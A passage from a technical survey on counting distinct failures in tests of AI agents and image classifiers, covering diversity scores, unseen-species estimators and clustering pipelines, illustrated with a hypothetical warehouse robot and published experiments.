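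The group count (2), the Vendi score (1.75) and the Kish number (1.6) are computed from the same 40 failures and the same similarities, so they differ only in how much weight they give the smaller group. With all-or-nothing similarity and equal weights, the Kish number is the Hill number of order 2. More generally, it is the order-2 member of a family of ecological measures in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) that combine species' proportions with a similarity matrix.

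The weights in the Kish number can be chosen to suit the purpose. Timm and colleagues weight each candidate by its estimated chance of passing a short screening test and then a longer confirmation test. Candidates that never succeed have zero weight, so a large pool of them does not affect the redundancy factor. Agent testers could likewise give safe runs zero weight. Finding more safe runs would then leave the Kish number unchanged, whereas it raises an unfiltered QD-score. Testers could also weight failures by severity. If each low-obstacle collision counted three times as much as a late-braking one, the robot's Kish number would be (30 + 30)² ÷ (30² + 30²) = 2.

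Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two candidates as the share of their building blocks that they have in common, leaving out blocks that every candidate contains. For example, a candidate made of blocks A, B and C and one made of B, C and D share two of four blocks, so their similarity is 0.5. Because this measures how the candidates are built, two candidates with no blocks in common could still exploit the same weakness.

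### How the similarity rule changes the answer

The robot's scores of 1.75 and 1.6 relied on a similarity function that was given the cause of every failure. Testers who knew the causes could count defects without a diversity score. In practice, testers have to base similarity on something they can observe, and this can change the scores greatly.

The table below applies six rules to the same 40 failures. For the fourth rule, suppose that 14 of the 24 failing cells contain one failure each, 6 contain two, 2 contain three and 2 contain four.

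| Similarity rule | Vendi score | Kish number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the same cause, 0 otherwise | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 for the same cause, 0 otherwise | 3.22 | 1.77 |
| 1 for the same cause, 0.5 otherwise | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| 1 for the same cell, 0 otherwise | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| 1 for any two collisions | 1 | 1 |
| 0 for any two different runs | 40 | 40 |

Using the grid to define similarity brings back the over-counting that the new measures were meant to avoid. Friedman and Dieng criticise counts of filled cells because they depend on the choice of bin size, but their own score also needs a similarity function, and choosing one is another way of choosing a descriptor.

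The second row uses a similarity of 0.9 for failures with the same cause, which is more realistic than 1 because real crashes with the same cause are rarely identical. This small change nearly doubles the Vendi score, because the slight differences between failures add up. The effect gets stronger as the log grows, so a longer search could raise the Vendi score without finding a new defect. With 300 late-braking failures and 100 low-obstacle failures, the Vendi score under the same rule would be 4.2, while the Kish number would stay at about 1.8.

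Lower orders worsen this problem because they make the score more sensitive both to rare defects and to harmless variation within a common defect. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, since those orders are sensitive to rare items. At order 0.1, the robot's score is 1.97 under the first rule, close to the true count of two defects, but 32 under the second.

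Many similarity functions are based on distance and have a width setting that has the same role as cell size. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d² ÷ (2σ²)), where d is the distance and σ is the width. Suppose two crashes happen at 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. With a width of 0.1, their similarity is 0.14, so together they count as 1.76 failures on the Kish measure. With a width of 0.5, their similarity is 0.92, and they count as 1.04.

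Lin and colleagues describe a grid-free version of the QD-score that also depends on the scale used. Each solution adds a smooth bump to the behaviour space, with a height equal to the solution's quality. The score is the total volume under the bumps, counting only the highest bump where they overlap. In two dimensions, an isolated solution far from the edges contributes its quality times 2πσ², where σ is the bump's width. Doubling the width quadruples this contribution, just as changing the bin size changes the number of cells that a defect fills.

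### Estimating what is still unfound

All these measures describe failures that testers have already found. Ecologists who have trapped some of the species in a forest often want to know how many they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, with each test input corresponding to an animal and each kind of program behaviour to a species. Its central hypothesis is that the species seen only once or twice contain almost all the available information about the unseen ones.

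The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next observation will belong to a new species:

chance of a new species = f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library and treated each distinct path that inputs took through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million.

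Chao's estimator gives the number of species still unseen, using f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

unseen species ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If f₂ is zero, the estimate is f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ 2. The full formulas also multiply by (n − 1) ÷ n, which makes little difference in large samples. Böhme describes the result as a lower bound in general, because one cannot tell from a sample how many extremely rare species exist.

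A small example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates both estimators. It sorts 15 answers from a language model into six meanings, which appeared 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, and assumes another 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each. Three meanings appeared once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3 ÷ 15 = 20%, close to the true value of 21%. Chao's estimate is 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen meanings, which is valid as a lower bound but far below the assumed total of 21.

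Small samples also make both estimates unstable. If one of the eight identical answers had instead matched a meaning that otherwise appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate would have been 13% and Chao's would have been 0.67. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the Good-Turing estimate towards 50%, more strongly when single sightings dominate the sample. The corrected estimate in their example was 20.4%, and across 360 experiments the correction made estimates more stable in small samples with many rare species.

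Testers may also want to know how many new species a longer search would find. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts this for a second sample as large as the first by alternately adding and subtracting the numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, illustrate it with butterflies that Corbet trapped in Malaya over two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and the full sum, 118 − 74 + 44 − …, predicts 75 new species in another two years. The formula becomes unreliable when the second sample is larger than the first. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothed versions work for second samples up to roughly log n times the size of the first, where n is the number of observations in the first sample, and that no estimator can guarantee accurate predictions for substantially larger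 samples.

### What counts as one species

Testers could conclude from the same log that the search is finished or has barely begun, depending on what they treat as a species. The next table uses the warehouse robot's 40 failures, distributed over cells as before, on the assumption that random testing found them.

| One species is | Found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next failure is new | Estimated unseen |
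|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A failing cell | 24 | 14 | 6 | 35% | 16 |
| An individual failure | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 760 |

The estimate of 16 unseen cells may be sound, but it does not mean that the robot has 16 more problems, because late braking alone could cause crashes in all 16 cells.

Species that are too fine can still help set an upper limit on the chance of finding a new defect. If each cell contained failures from only one defect, a failure from a new defect would have to land in a new cell, so the chance of finding one could be no higher than 35%. This limit may not hold for the warehouse robot, because two of its cells contain failures from both defects. Böhme uses similar reasoning for a search that has found no errors, where the chance of taking a new path limits the chance of revealing an error.

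People also make mistakes when they assign species. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time. Any statistical guarantee about untested behaviour depends on the tool or person that labels each run.

The guarantees also cover only what the search can generate, so the first row's estimate of no unseen defects does not apply to wet floors, which the simulator never produced.

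### Why adaptive searches cause trouble

These estimators assume that every observation comes from the same distribution, so each species keeps the same chance of appearing throughout. Standard versions also assume that the observations are independent. Random testing satisfies both assumptions, but MAP-Elites violates both because it creates new scenarios from elites it has already found.

Suppose the warehouse robot's testers slightly change the scenario for each of the 14 failures that are alone in their cells, and each new run crashes in the same cell as before. No cell now has exactly one failure, so the Good-Turing estimate drops from 35% to zero, and Chao's estimate of unseen cells also drops to zero. Both estimates now imply that there are no new cells left to find, even though the testers have learned almost nothing about the rest of the space.

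Adaptive searches can also make the estimates too high. In Böhme's experiment, AFL seemed to be approaching a limit of about 3,000 paths after nearly six hours, and the estimated total was too low. AFL then suddenly discovered many more paths. By 12 hours it had found 4,944, and the estimated total was about 6,370, which was too high. After a week it had found only 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408.

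Applying the estimators to a finished archive would be a more basic mistake. The archive keeps only one run per cell, so every filled cell would count as a species seen once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new species would be 100% however long the search had run. Testers need the full log of runs.

Böhme argues that the bias fades for fuzzers like AFL. As discoveries become rarer, the set of inputs that AFL modifies stops changing, and the search becomes more like sampling from a fixed distribution. He tested this on six programs with ten runs of 100 hours each, and the bias shrank over time, although it was large around sudden surges. The bias might fade in the same way in a quality-diversity search once its archive stopped changing, but a search with a few thousand runs and a grid of similar size may never reach that point. Böhme also excludes tools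 that systematically choose a new path for every input, because they can't repeat a path they have already taken.

He suggests several remedies for the period before a search settles:

- Analyse the program in advance to predict when a surge of discoveries is likely.
- Use the estimated completeness of the sample to predict how large the bias is, and correct for it.
- Forecast the number of discoveries repeatedly during the search, compare each forecast with what happens, and adjust later forecasts by the observed error.

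He presented these as directions for future work and recommended testing the estimators separately for each search method. Correcting estimates using past errors is the easiest to apply to agents because it needs only the log, but it would miss a surge unlike any earlier one.

Testers can avoid the problem by setting aside some runs for purely random scenarios and applying the estimators only to those. The 1,000 random scenarios at the start of the Lunar Lander search by Mazouni and colleagues could be used this way. The estimate then describes what more random testing would find, so a defect that random scenarios almost never trigger would hardly affect it, even if a directed search could find that defect easily.

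## Grouping recorded failures by similarity

Testers can use a clustering algorithm to group failures instead of sorting them by hand. They often report the number of clusters as the number of distinct failures. That number depends on which information about each failure the algorithm compares and how similar two failures must be to share a cluster.

### Trajectories and k-means

After its search, *The Pursuit of Diversity* clusters the trajectories of the failing runs. For a parking agent and a self-driving car, a trajectory lists the agent's position at each step. For a humanoid, it lists the robot's vertical movement, which reveals falls. The procedure has four steps:

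1. Add zeros to the end of the shorter trajectories until all have the same length.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the trajectories vary most and describes each trajectory by a few numbers.
3. Group the results with k-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each failure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
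4. Raise K only if this improves the silhouette score by at least 20%.

The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one failure, let a be its average distance to the other failures in its cluster, and b its average distance to the failures in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the result is 0.75. The score for a whole clustering is the average of this result over all failures. A score near 1 indicates tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 indicates that many failures lie on the border between clusters.

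The score is undefined for a single cluster because calculating b requires a second one. Testers can use the 20% rule to compare three clusters with two, but not to decide whether to split the failures at all, so they need a separate rule to recognise an agent with only one defect. The score also doesn't help when there are very few failures, and a typical search on the humanoid found only one or two.

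The warehouse robot is an easier case for the rule. Suppose the testers describe each crash only by the robot's speed on impact. The robot carries one of six loads, and heavier loads make braking less effective, so the 30 late-braking crashes form six bunches of five, between 0.40 and 0.94 metres per second. The robot hits undetected low obstacles at full speed, which is slightly higher in wide aisles, so these ten crashes form two bunches of five, between 1.24 and 1.35 metres per second. Within each bunch, neighbouring speeds are 0.01 metres per second apart. The gaps between bunches are 0.06 for late braking and 0.03 for low obstacles.

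| Clusters | How k-means divides the 40 crashes | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One cluster per defect | 0.71 |
| 7 | One per load, plus one for low obstacles | 0.80 |
| 8 | One per bunch | 0.76 |

Seven clusters give the highest silhouette score, so testers who went by the score alone would report seven distinct failures. Under the 20% rule, testers would choose more than two clusters only if doing so gave a score of at least 0.85. No larger number of clusters scores that high, so they would correctly report two failures.

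But suppose each load had exposed a different defect. The impact speeds and therefore the scores would be the same, so the rule would still give two clusters even though the robot had seven defects. *The Pursuit of Diversity* describes the 20% requirement as a conservative way to avoid splits caused by noise, but it can also make the rule under-count defects. And because no silhouette can exceed 1, a 20% improvement is impossible once a clustering scores above about 0.83.

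Padding with zeros can increase the distance between similar failures. Suppose the robot crashes into the same shelf in two runs, at step 30 and at step 40, and the shelf is ten metres from the origin of the map. For the last ten steps, one trajectory contains zeros while the other contains positions about ten metres from the origin. This adds about 32 to the distance between the two trajectories. Two paths that differed by half a metre at each of 40 steps would have a distance of only about 3. Clustering may therefore separate early crashes from late ones, even when the robot made the same mistake.

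### Driving failures as sequences of events

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway where a second car tries to provoke a collision. It excluded collisions that the second car caused by unsafe manoeuvres, such as cutting in too close, and then reduced the remaining failures in two stages.

The first stage removes near-duplicates. It describes each crash with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps. If the distance between two crashes' sets of numbers is below a threshold, only one of the crashes counts. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated this threshold on about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand into similar and distinct. The threshold therefore reflects which crashes look alike to people, so the number of crashes that remain may not match the number of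 causes.

A small change in the similarity threshold can greatly change the number of groups. Suppose the warehouse robot's testers link any two crashes whose impact speeds differ by no more than a threshold, and treat all crashes connected by a chain of links as one group.

| Threshold (metres per second) | Late-braking groups | Low-obstacle groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Joined with low obstacles | Joined with late braking | 1 |
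| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 increases the number of groups from two to seven. The testers could pick the right value only if they already knew that a gap of 0.06 comes from a heavier load and a gap of 0.30 from a different defect.

Humeniuk and colleagues recognise that such measurements can separate failures that a person would call the same, such as two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions. Their second stage therefore compares events, giving each time step a code for what happened, for example that the other car cut in, that it braked in the same lane, or that nothing notable occurred. The distance between two runs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of codes needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's. The method links each run to the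 runs most similar to it, and the Leiden algorithm then finds groups with many strong links inside them and few between them.

This reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 patterns. Humeniuk and colleagues watched videos from the clusters and found that the main patterns fell into two categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and inadequate braking. Someone could therefore count about 200, 12 or 2 failures in the same log, depending on how they group them. None of these counts shows which failures a single fix would remove together.

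Comparing events also has a weakness, because steps without an event have a code too. Suppose the other car cuts in at step 4 and then brakes, and the cars collide at step 9. If the same sequence happens two steps earlier, the distance between the runs is 2, because two empty steps must be deleted. If the cut-in never happens but the braking and collision stay at the same steps, the distance is only 1. By this measure, the crash without a cut-in is more similar to the original than the same crash two steps earlier.

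The order of the stages also matters. Two rear-end collisions may have almost identical final eight steps, even though one began with a cut-in much earlier. The first stage would delete one of them before the second stage could compare their events.

### Clusters of misclassified images

Much of the research on clustering failures concerns image classifiers, where a failure is a single wrong prediction and there is no trajectory. An early method, HUDD, compares what happened inside the network. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, describe how it works:

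1. For each misclassified image, work backwards from the output and give every neuron a relevance score for its contribution to the wrong answer. The scores for one layer of the network form a heatmap.
2. Compute the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images.
3. Start with every image in its own cluster and merge similar clusters step by step. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely improves compactness.
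4. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layer whose clusters are most compact.

HUDD produced 14 to 20 clusters for five of the six networks tested. It produced 71 for the sixth, which located points on a face, because Fahmy and colleagues ran the clustering separately for seven parts of the face.

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which companies that buy a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced SAFE, which compares only the images. SAFE passes them through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and uses the features it produces to measure similarity. It shortens the list of features with PCA and groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. An image with enough neighbours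 within a set distance becomes a core point. Core points within that distance of each other form a cluster with their neighbours, and any remaining images are labelled "noise". SAFE is easier to apply than HUDD, but its features come from VGG-16 rather than from the network that made the mistakes.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) also used VGG-16, but added the image's true class and the tested network's incorrect prediction to its 512 features. They compressed the combined features with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar items close together, and clustered the results with HDBSCAN. This version of DBSCAN covers a range of distances and keeps the clusters that persist longest as the distance changes.

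This pipeline found between 85 and 187 clusters per classifier, including 85 and 137 for two classifiers of the same handwritten digits. Aghababaeyan and colleagues assume that each cluster corresponds to one fault, but the added labels may account for some of the clusters. Each dataset has ten classes, so there are 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong one. If blur makes a network misread several digits in different ways, the labels separate those images even though they share a cause.

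HUDD can avoid this kind of split. Fahmy and colleagues tested it on a network that sorted a driver's gaze into eight directions, none of which was straight ahead. The network gave various wrong answers for images of eyes looking straight ahead, and HUDD placed these images in one cluster.

### What each method merges and splits

All these methods would put two identical failures together. They differ in which variations they ignore.

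| Method | What it compares | Failures it may merge | Failures it may split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of scenarios | Starting settings | Different mistakes from similar starts | One mistake from different starts |
| Padded trajectories with k-means | Position or height throughout the run | Different mistakes along similar paths | One mistake at different places or times |
| Dynasto, duplicate removal | Positions and speeds in the last eight steps | Crashes with different build-ups but the same ending | One manoeuvre with slightly different measurements |
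| Dynasto, clusters | Order and timing of events | Crashes with the same events but different causes | The same events with different pauses |
| HUDD | Relevance of neurons inside the tested network | Different wrong answers that rely on similar neurons | One cause that affects different neurons |
| SAFE | Image features from another network | Similar images that fail for different reasons | One cause in images that look different |
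| HDBSCAN with labels | Image features, true class and wrong class | Similar images with the same wrong answer | One cause that leads to several wrong answers |

No method compares only the final state, although Dynasto's duplicate removal comes close. Comparing only the final state would put all 40 of the warehouse robot's collisions in one group.

### From a cluster to a cause

The failures in a compact cluster are similar in the chosen measurements. Testers who treat the cluster as one defect have to assume that similar failures share a cause and that failures with the same cause are similar, but either assumption can be wrong.

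The second fails in Fahmy and colleagues' gaze detector example. Two separate clusters contained images that the network misclassified because the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. The suggested remedy for both was retraining with more such images. If one round of retraining fixed both, the two clusters would represent one defect.

Fahmy and colleagues also checked whether the clusters had recognisable causes. They used simulated images, so they knew settings such as the angle of the head and how far the eye was open. They used their knowledge of the task to list values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side. A cluster passed if at least one setting had a variance at least 50% lower within the cluster than among all misclassified images, and an average near one of the listed values. The pass rates were 87% for the gaze detector, 88% for a head-position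 detector and 57% for a drowsiness detector.

Those rates are good evidence that most clusters have a shared feature an engineer could notice. Many of the clusters that failed the check had one too, such as visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. But the check cannot show that the shared feature caused the errors. Any number of clusters can also pass because of the same feature, so the check is little help in judging whether the number of clusters is right.

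The team behind SAFE ran a stronger test in which they knew the causes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, deliberately introduced problems such as poor lighting into test images for six networks, and compared 99 clustering pipelines. They used two main measures:

- Purity is the largest share of a cluster's images that come from the same introduced cause.
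- Coverage is the share of causes that account for a majority of the images in at least one cluster.

The best pipelines reached an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes. Few clusters mixed causes and few causes were missing, so these pipelines probably don't under-count by much.

Purity and coverage reveal much less about over-counting. Both would be 100% if every failure had its own cluster. They would also be 100% if the warehouse robot's crashes were divided into seven or eight clusters, although there are only two defects. In their k-means runs, Attaoui and colleagues considered only values of K from 5 to 35, so a network with two causes of failure would always have had at least five clusters.

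The clusters were meant to help engineers find causes, and extra clusters do little harm for that purpose. In an earlier user study, the team found that an analyst could correctly identify the cause by inspecting five random images per cluster. For the gaze detector, HUDD would reduce the number of images to inspect from 5,371 to 80. An engineer who sees the same problem in two clusters can merge them, but published cluster counts usually don't include this correction.

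### Noise points and rare defects

Density-based algorithms treat isolated failures as noise and leave them out of every cluster. In experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 3% to 9% of the misclassified test images were noise. They deleted these images because, under their definition, an image outside every cluster had no fault. They also argued that the number of clusters could then serve as a minimum number of faults. But if two clusters had the same cause, this minimum would be too high.

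Some noise points may be odd images with no broader significance, but others may be the only examples of a rare defect. Suppose the warehouse robot had hit a low obstacle three times instead of ten, and the algorithm required at least five failures per cluster. The algorithm would label all three as noise, and testers who deleted them would conclude that late braking was the only defect.

Attaoui and colleagues found some evidence against this worry: their best pipelines still worked well when some causes accounted for less than 10% of the failing images. But a small share of a large collection can contain enough images to form a dense group. Searches on agents often find far fewer failures, and three crashes are hard to recognise as a cluster whatever their share of the total.

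Humeniuk and colleagues chose the Leiden algorithm partly because it assigns every failure to a cluster, so there are no outliers for a person to inspect. A rare defect may still be missed. If the method links each run to its ten most similar runs, and a defect has caused only three failures, each of those failures has at least eight links to runs with other causes and may be put in one of their clusters. Listing the isolated failures separately and inspecting them by hand would be safer, and takes little time with a few dozen failures.

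### How much the choice of pipeline matters

Engineers who test real systems rarely know the causes of failures in advance, so they usually choose a pipeline by how compact its clusters are. Attaoui and colleagues note in their paper on SAFE that only internal measures, such as the silhouette, are available when the causes are unknown.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, measured how much each step affects these scores. They clustered the mistakes of networks that detect malicious Android apps and networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The best pipeline in both cases combined UMAP with DBSCAN. They then changed one step at a time.

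| Pipeline | Silhouette, Android apps | Silhouette, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Best pipeline | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Features from another network | 0.58 | 0.16 or 0.43 |
| PCA instead of UMAP | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| HDBSCAN instead of DBSCAN | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| K-means instead of DBSCAN | 0.51 | 0.17 |

A single change to the pipeline can therefore turn well-separated clusters into barely separated ones. The low scores for PCA and k-means may not hold for agents' trajectories, which are a very different kind of data, but they are a reason to try more than one pipeline there too.

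A higher silhouette score does not guarantee clusters that are closer to the causes. UMAP moves similar items together before clustering, so a silhouette computed afterwards may partly measure the effect of UMAP. This doesn't always happen: when Attaoui and colleagues checked the head-position detector, the silhouette was similar before and after compression. Leaving noise points out of the score would also favour DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, because k-means has to assign every failure to a cluster, including those that fit none well.

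Besides measuring compactness, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of a randomly chosen cluster from the best pipeline, which were much more uniform than those of a cluster from another pipeline. They also retrained the networks on three clusters per dataset. The plots add little independent evidence, because a pipeline selected for compactness should produce uniform clusters. Retraining is the more relevant test because it checks whether the failures in a cluster disappear together.

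### Whether behaviour is closer to the cause

*The Pursuit of Diversity* justifies its clusters as "behavior-grounded", meaning they reflect differences in what the agent did rather than superficial differences between scenarios. This justification is reasonable. In the parking task, 20 of the 24 numbers in a scenario describe parking slots. If the car turns too late and hits its neighbour, most of those slots probably had no effect. Clustering the scenarios could split this failure into many groups, even though the trajectories would look much the same.

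However, behaviour helps separate the defects only if the recorded behaviour differs between them. If the warehouse robot's log contains only positions, both defects look like a robot driving along its route into an obstacle. If the log also contains speeds, the defects are easier to separate, because the robot slows before a late-braking crash but not before hitting an obstacle it failed to detect.

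Sometimes the scenario indicates the cause of a failure better than the behaviour does. The height of the warehouse robot's obstacles, for example, separates the two defects even if the log contains no speeds. Since either kind of grouping can misrepresent the causes, testers could cluster the same failures by scenario and by behaviour, then start by inspecting those that are grouped differently.

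## Search experiments that score the same failures in several ways

Researchers who propose a new search method usually test it against older ones on the same agent. Some score the failures by several measures, and which method found the most variety often depends on the measure. Because the failures being scored are the same, these differences help show what each measure is sensitive to.

### Varied landings and similar crashes

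Mazouni and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment is probably the clearest case where many filled cells may come from one defect. They compared four search methods in Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Taxi, gave each method 5,000 runs, and repeated every search with ten random seeds. Random testing was the baseline. MAP-Elites and Novelty Search were the quality-diversity methods, although Novelty Search does not use reward and searches only for new behaviour. The fourth method, MDPFuzz, tests agents by fuzzing and favours scenarios that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states.

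Mazouni and colleagues counted the failing runs and the failing cells on a 50 by 50 grid. They also measured how spread out the failures' final states were by averaging each one's distance to its three nearest neighbours. The table compares each method in Lunar Lander with random testing.

| | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
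| Failing cells | 189% more | 138% more | About the same |
| Spread of failures' final states | Up to 30% lower | Up to 30% lower | About 10% higher |

By failing cells, MAP-Elites found almost three times as much variety as random testing. By final states, it found less.

The two measures describe different moments in a run. The cell depends on the lander's position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, but the run can still fail after that. A lander that comes down beside the pad has to cross the terrain to reach it and may crash on the way. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the landers first touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. If so, a single weakness, trouble getting past that edge, could have filled cells across much of the grid.

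They still conclude that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults, and that final states alone don't fully capture this diversity. The same results could support the opposite conclusion, that the grid counted one problem many times.

The lower spread is weaker evidence for a shared edge than it may seem, because nearest-neighbour distances shrink when the same region contains more points. MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing. If both methods' failures covered the same region, having three times as many would reduce the distances by about 42% if the final states varied in two dimensions, 31% in three and 13% in eight. The lander's state consists of eight numbers, but crashed landers probably vary in fewer independent ways, so much of the 30% drop could come from the number of failures. Measuring the spread on random samples of equal size would remove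 this effect.

Mazouni and colleagues also did not test their interpretation directly, either by counting the edges that the landers hit or by retraining the agent to see whether the failures disappeared together. Even crashes at one edge could have two causes, such as sliding too fast and tilting too far. The experiment therefore shows how one defect could fill many cells, but it does not confirm that this happened.

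It also shows why testers should count only the cells in which the oracle found a failure. When Mazouni and colleagues counted all filled cells, including those with only safe runs, MAP-Elites was just 14% ahead of random testing and Novelty Search at most 20% ahead.

### More failures without more failing cells

The other two environments gave different results. In Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56% more failures than random testing, MAP-Elites 30% more and MDPFuzz 17% more, but none of them differed significantly from random testing in the number of failing cells.

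In Taxi, MAP-Elites found up to 12% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found 23% fewer and MDPFuzz 27% fewer. The methods again found similar numbers of failing cells. MDPFuzz did best when measured by final states, with failures up to 50% more spread out than those of random testing. Its low number of failures probably explains part of that lead, for the same reason that a high number lowers the spread in Lunar Lander.

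Measured by failing cells, the advantage of quality-diversity search therefore appeared in only one of the three environments.

Mazouni and colleagues also repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with four descriptors. Each was a pair of averages over the run, such as the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. The choice of descriptor greatly affected Novelty Search, which found about 20% fewer failures than random testing with one descriptor and 90% more with another. MAP-Elites varied less, finding 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing. For every descriptor, the methods reached similar numbers of failing cells, even when Novelty Search found nearly twice as many failures as random testing.

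This may be because random testing had already reached most of the cells in which the robot can fail, leaving few for a better search to add, or because the extra failures were variants of those already found. Either way, a count of failing runs would have greatly exaggerated the gain in variety.

In their follow-up on random runs, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni and colleagues used the variation between runs to define a generic descriptor that requires no knowledge of the task. They conclude that quality-diversity search still improves the diversity of failures "without significantly reducing fault discovery". The earlier paper made the stronger claim that the search improved both.

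With a generic descriptor, testers don't have to choose one for each task, and they can't accidentally choose one that favours their own method. But the cells can still be hard to interpret. A developer can at least tell where to look from a cell for landers that touched down on the left at high speed, whereas a cell in a generic space may have no such meaning. One defect could also still produce many kinds of random variation and so fill many cells.

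### Fewer failures in more clusters

A search can also score higher on variety while finding fewer failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* compares its method, INDAGO-Nexus, with the earlier INDAGO. Both use a small neural network to predict which scenarios will make the agent fail, so they don't have to simulate every candidate. INDAGO looks only for likely failures, while INDAGO-Nexus also looks for scenarios that differ from those already selected. The table gives medians over 50 searches on the parking agent.

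| | INDAGO | INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 14.5 | 10 |
| Clusters of trajectories | 5 | 7 |
| Entropy across trajectory clusters | 49 | 62 |
| Entropy across scenario clusters | 0 | 64 |

INDAGO found more failures, but INDAGO-Nexus did better on all three diversity measures. It found 1.4 failures per cluster, compared with 2.9 for INDAGO. This comparison is more convincing than one that scores a search on how much of its own grid it fills, because INDAGO-Nexus searched for varied scenarios, while the clusters were based on trajectories.

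Still, the clusters contain very few failures. If a search finds ten failures in seven clusters, at least four of those clusters must contain only one failure. Losing a few failures, or moving them to a neighbouring cluster, could eliminate the two-cluster lead. Clustering by position could also count the same steering mistake several times if the car made it near several parking slots.

INDAGO's entropy of 0 across scenario clusters means that, in a typical search, all its failing scenarios fell into one cluster, but their trajectories fell into five. Scenarios that a clustering algorithm groups together can therefore lead to quite different behaviour.

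The results for the self-driving car were less stable. The paper's headline improvement of 83% comes from the median number of clusters, which was 5.5 for INDAGO-Nexus and 3 for INDAGO. However, the middle half of the INDAGO-Nexus searches covered a range of six clusters, more than twice the difference between the medians. Measured by entropy, INDAGO-Nexus had more varied trajectories (72 against 34), but INDAGO had slightly more varied scenarios (62 against 57).

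*The Pursuit of Diversity* also tested different ways of choosing which scenarios to run. For the self-driving car, a version that always chose the scenario most likely to fail found 50 failures in six clusters. A version that balanced likelihood against variety found only 30 failures, but in five clusters. In the parking task, the balanced version found more failures and more clusters, so seeking variety doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures found.

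For the humanoid, INDAGO found a median of two failures and INDAGO-Nexus found one, and each reached one cluster. With so few failures, neither entropy nor a cluster count can reveal much about variety.

### Thousands of "unique" crashes

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which is unrelated to the 2018 paper with a similar title. They ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each in three environments, and repeated every search five times. The environments were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot described earlier; and CARLA, a realistic driving simulator.

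Kang and colleagues mainly count "unique crashes". They treat two crashes as distinct if either the initial seed (the starting scenario) or the trajectory differs. They justify this with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions. The car might misjudge the distance in one run and respond too slowly in the other, so the two crashes could have different causes.

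The definition counts crashes with different trajectories separately, even if they have the same cause. In an environment with continuous positions and speeds, almost any change to the scenario alters the trajectory slightly, so the count is close to the number of failing scenarios, excluding exact repeats.

To exclude crashes that no agent could reasonably have avoided, Kang and colleagues ran each failing scenario with a second, independently trained agent and kept the crash only if that agent succeeded. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses several different agents to select scenarios that are difficult but solvable. These checks make it more likely that a failure reflects a weakness in the tested agent, but they don't identify the weakness or show whether two failures come from the same one.

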